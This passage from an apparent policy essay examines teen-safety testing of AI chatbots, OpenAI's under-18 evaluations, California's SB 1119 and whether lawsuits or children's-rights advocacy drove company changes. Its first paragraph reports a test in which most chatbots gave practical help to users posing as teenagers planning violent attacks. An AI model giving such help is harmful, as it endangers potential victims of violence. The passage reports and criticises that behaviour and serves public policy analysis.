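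In another test, published with CNN in March 2026, researchers used ten popular chatbots while posing as teenage boys planning violent attacks. Eight usually gave some practical help, and only Claude reliably discouraged the user.

In August 2026 OpenAI began to publish its own under-18 tests, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. Outsiders can now compare scores from one model to the next. But the company chooses and marks the tests, and a good score does not help a teenager whom ChatGPT mistakes for an adult. If ChatGPT recognised eight in ten teenagers and followed the teenage rules in nine in ten risky conversations with those teenagers, the rules would govern only 72% of all teenagers' risky conversations. The others would get whatever protection adults have.

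Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks how well OpenAI detects teenagers who log out or give a false age, and how many families have linked their accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI has either figure. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) raises similar doubts about age prediction. The independent tests compare chatbots with one another, or one model with the next. None measured the effect of a company's rules for teenagers by giving the same prompts to teenage accounts before and after the rules were introduced.

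Companies have little reason to run such tests before launch. Participants at a UNICEF meeting on children's rights and AI said that testing takes time and money and can create legal or reputational risks, according to UNICEF's *From principles to practice*. A company that has found a danger to children and released the product anyway is easier to sue than one that never looked. Lawsuits therefore push companies to fix known problems but can also discourage them from looking for new ones. SB 1119's requirement for independent audits is one way to counter this.

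### Liability or advocacy?

Liability explains the timing of the changes much better than the Convention does. OpenAI and Character.AI acted after lawsuits and questions from regulators, and X acted after governments had blocked Grok or threatened fines. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that companies had not shown enough voluntary commitment to safety, and recommended legislation.

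Defenders of the Convention could reply that somebody had to persuade legislators that digital products should be designed with children in mind, and that children's rights campaigners had spent years doing so. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, passed in 2022, is very good evidence for this. It was modelled on Britain's code, and 5Rights Foundation was a sponsor. Its opening findings cite the Convention, though the United States has never ratified it. Buffy Wicks, one of the legislators who wrote the California code, was also among those O'Leary thanked for leading on SB 1119.

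A federal judge blocked California's 2022 law in 2023 on free-speech grounds, so it could do little to change products. American campaigners also didn't need the Convention to care about children online. Congress had passed a children's online privacy law in 1998, and Common Sense Media was founded in 2003. The families' lawsuits relied on ordinary American product-liability and negligence law, and would probably have gone ahead without any treaty. Children's rights advocacy deserves some credit for the ideas in California's laws, but very little for how quickly companies changed their chatbots.

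California had the campaigners, courts and responsive government that Simmons's theory requires, and they worked even though the United States has not ratified the Convention. That fits her view that treaties add least in stable democracies. The Convention could matter more to children in a country with weaker consumer law, but few such countries have as much leverage over an American company as California does.

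Liability also pushes companies to protect a narrower set of children's interests than the Convention covers. Parents can sue after a teenager's death because nobody warned them, but hardly anyone sues because a chatbot told a parent something a child wanted to keep private. SB 1119 requires alerts to parents about self-harm, and OpenAI says it limits what its alerts reveal. The Convention gives children a right to privacy, and the joint statement from ITU and its co-signatories adds that children gradually become able to exercise their rights independently of adults. An alert to a parent may save a life, but a teenager who expects one may stop confiding in the chatbot or use it without logging in.

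ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to the next, involves a similar conflict. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", and it argues that remembering past conversations helps the chatbot notice a child in trouble. But the feature also stores what the child has said. OpenAI's blueprint recommends letting parents turn it off, but does not propose giving the teenager an equal say.
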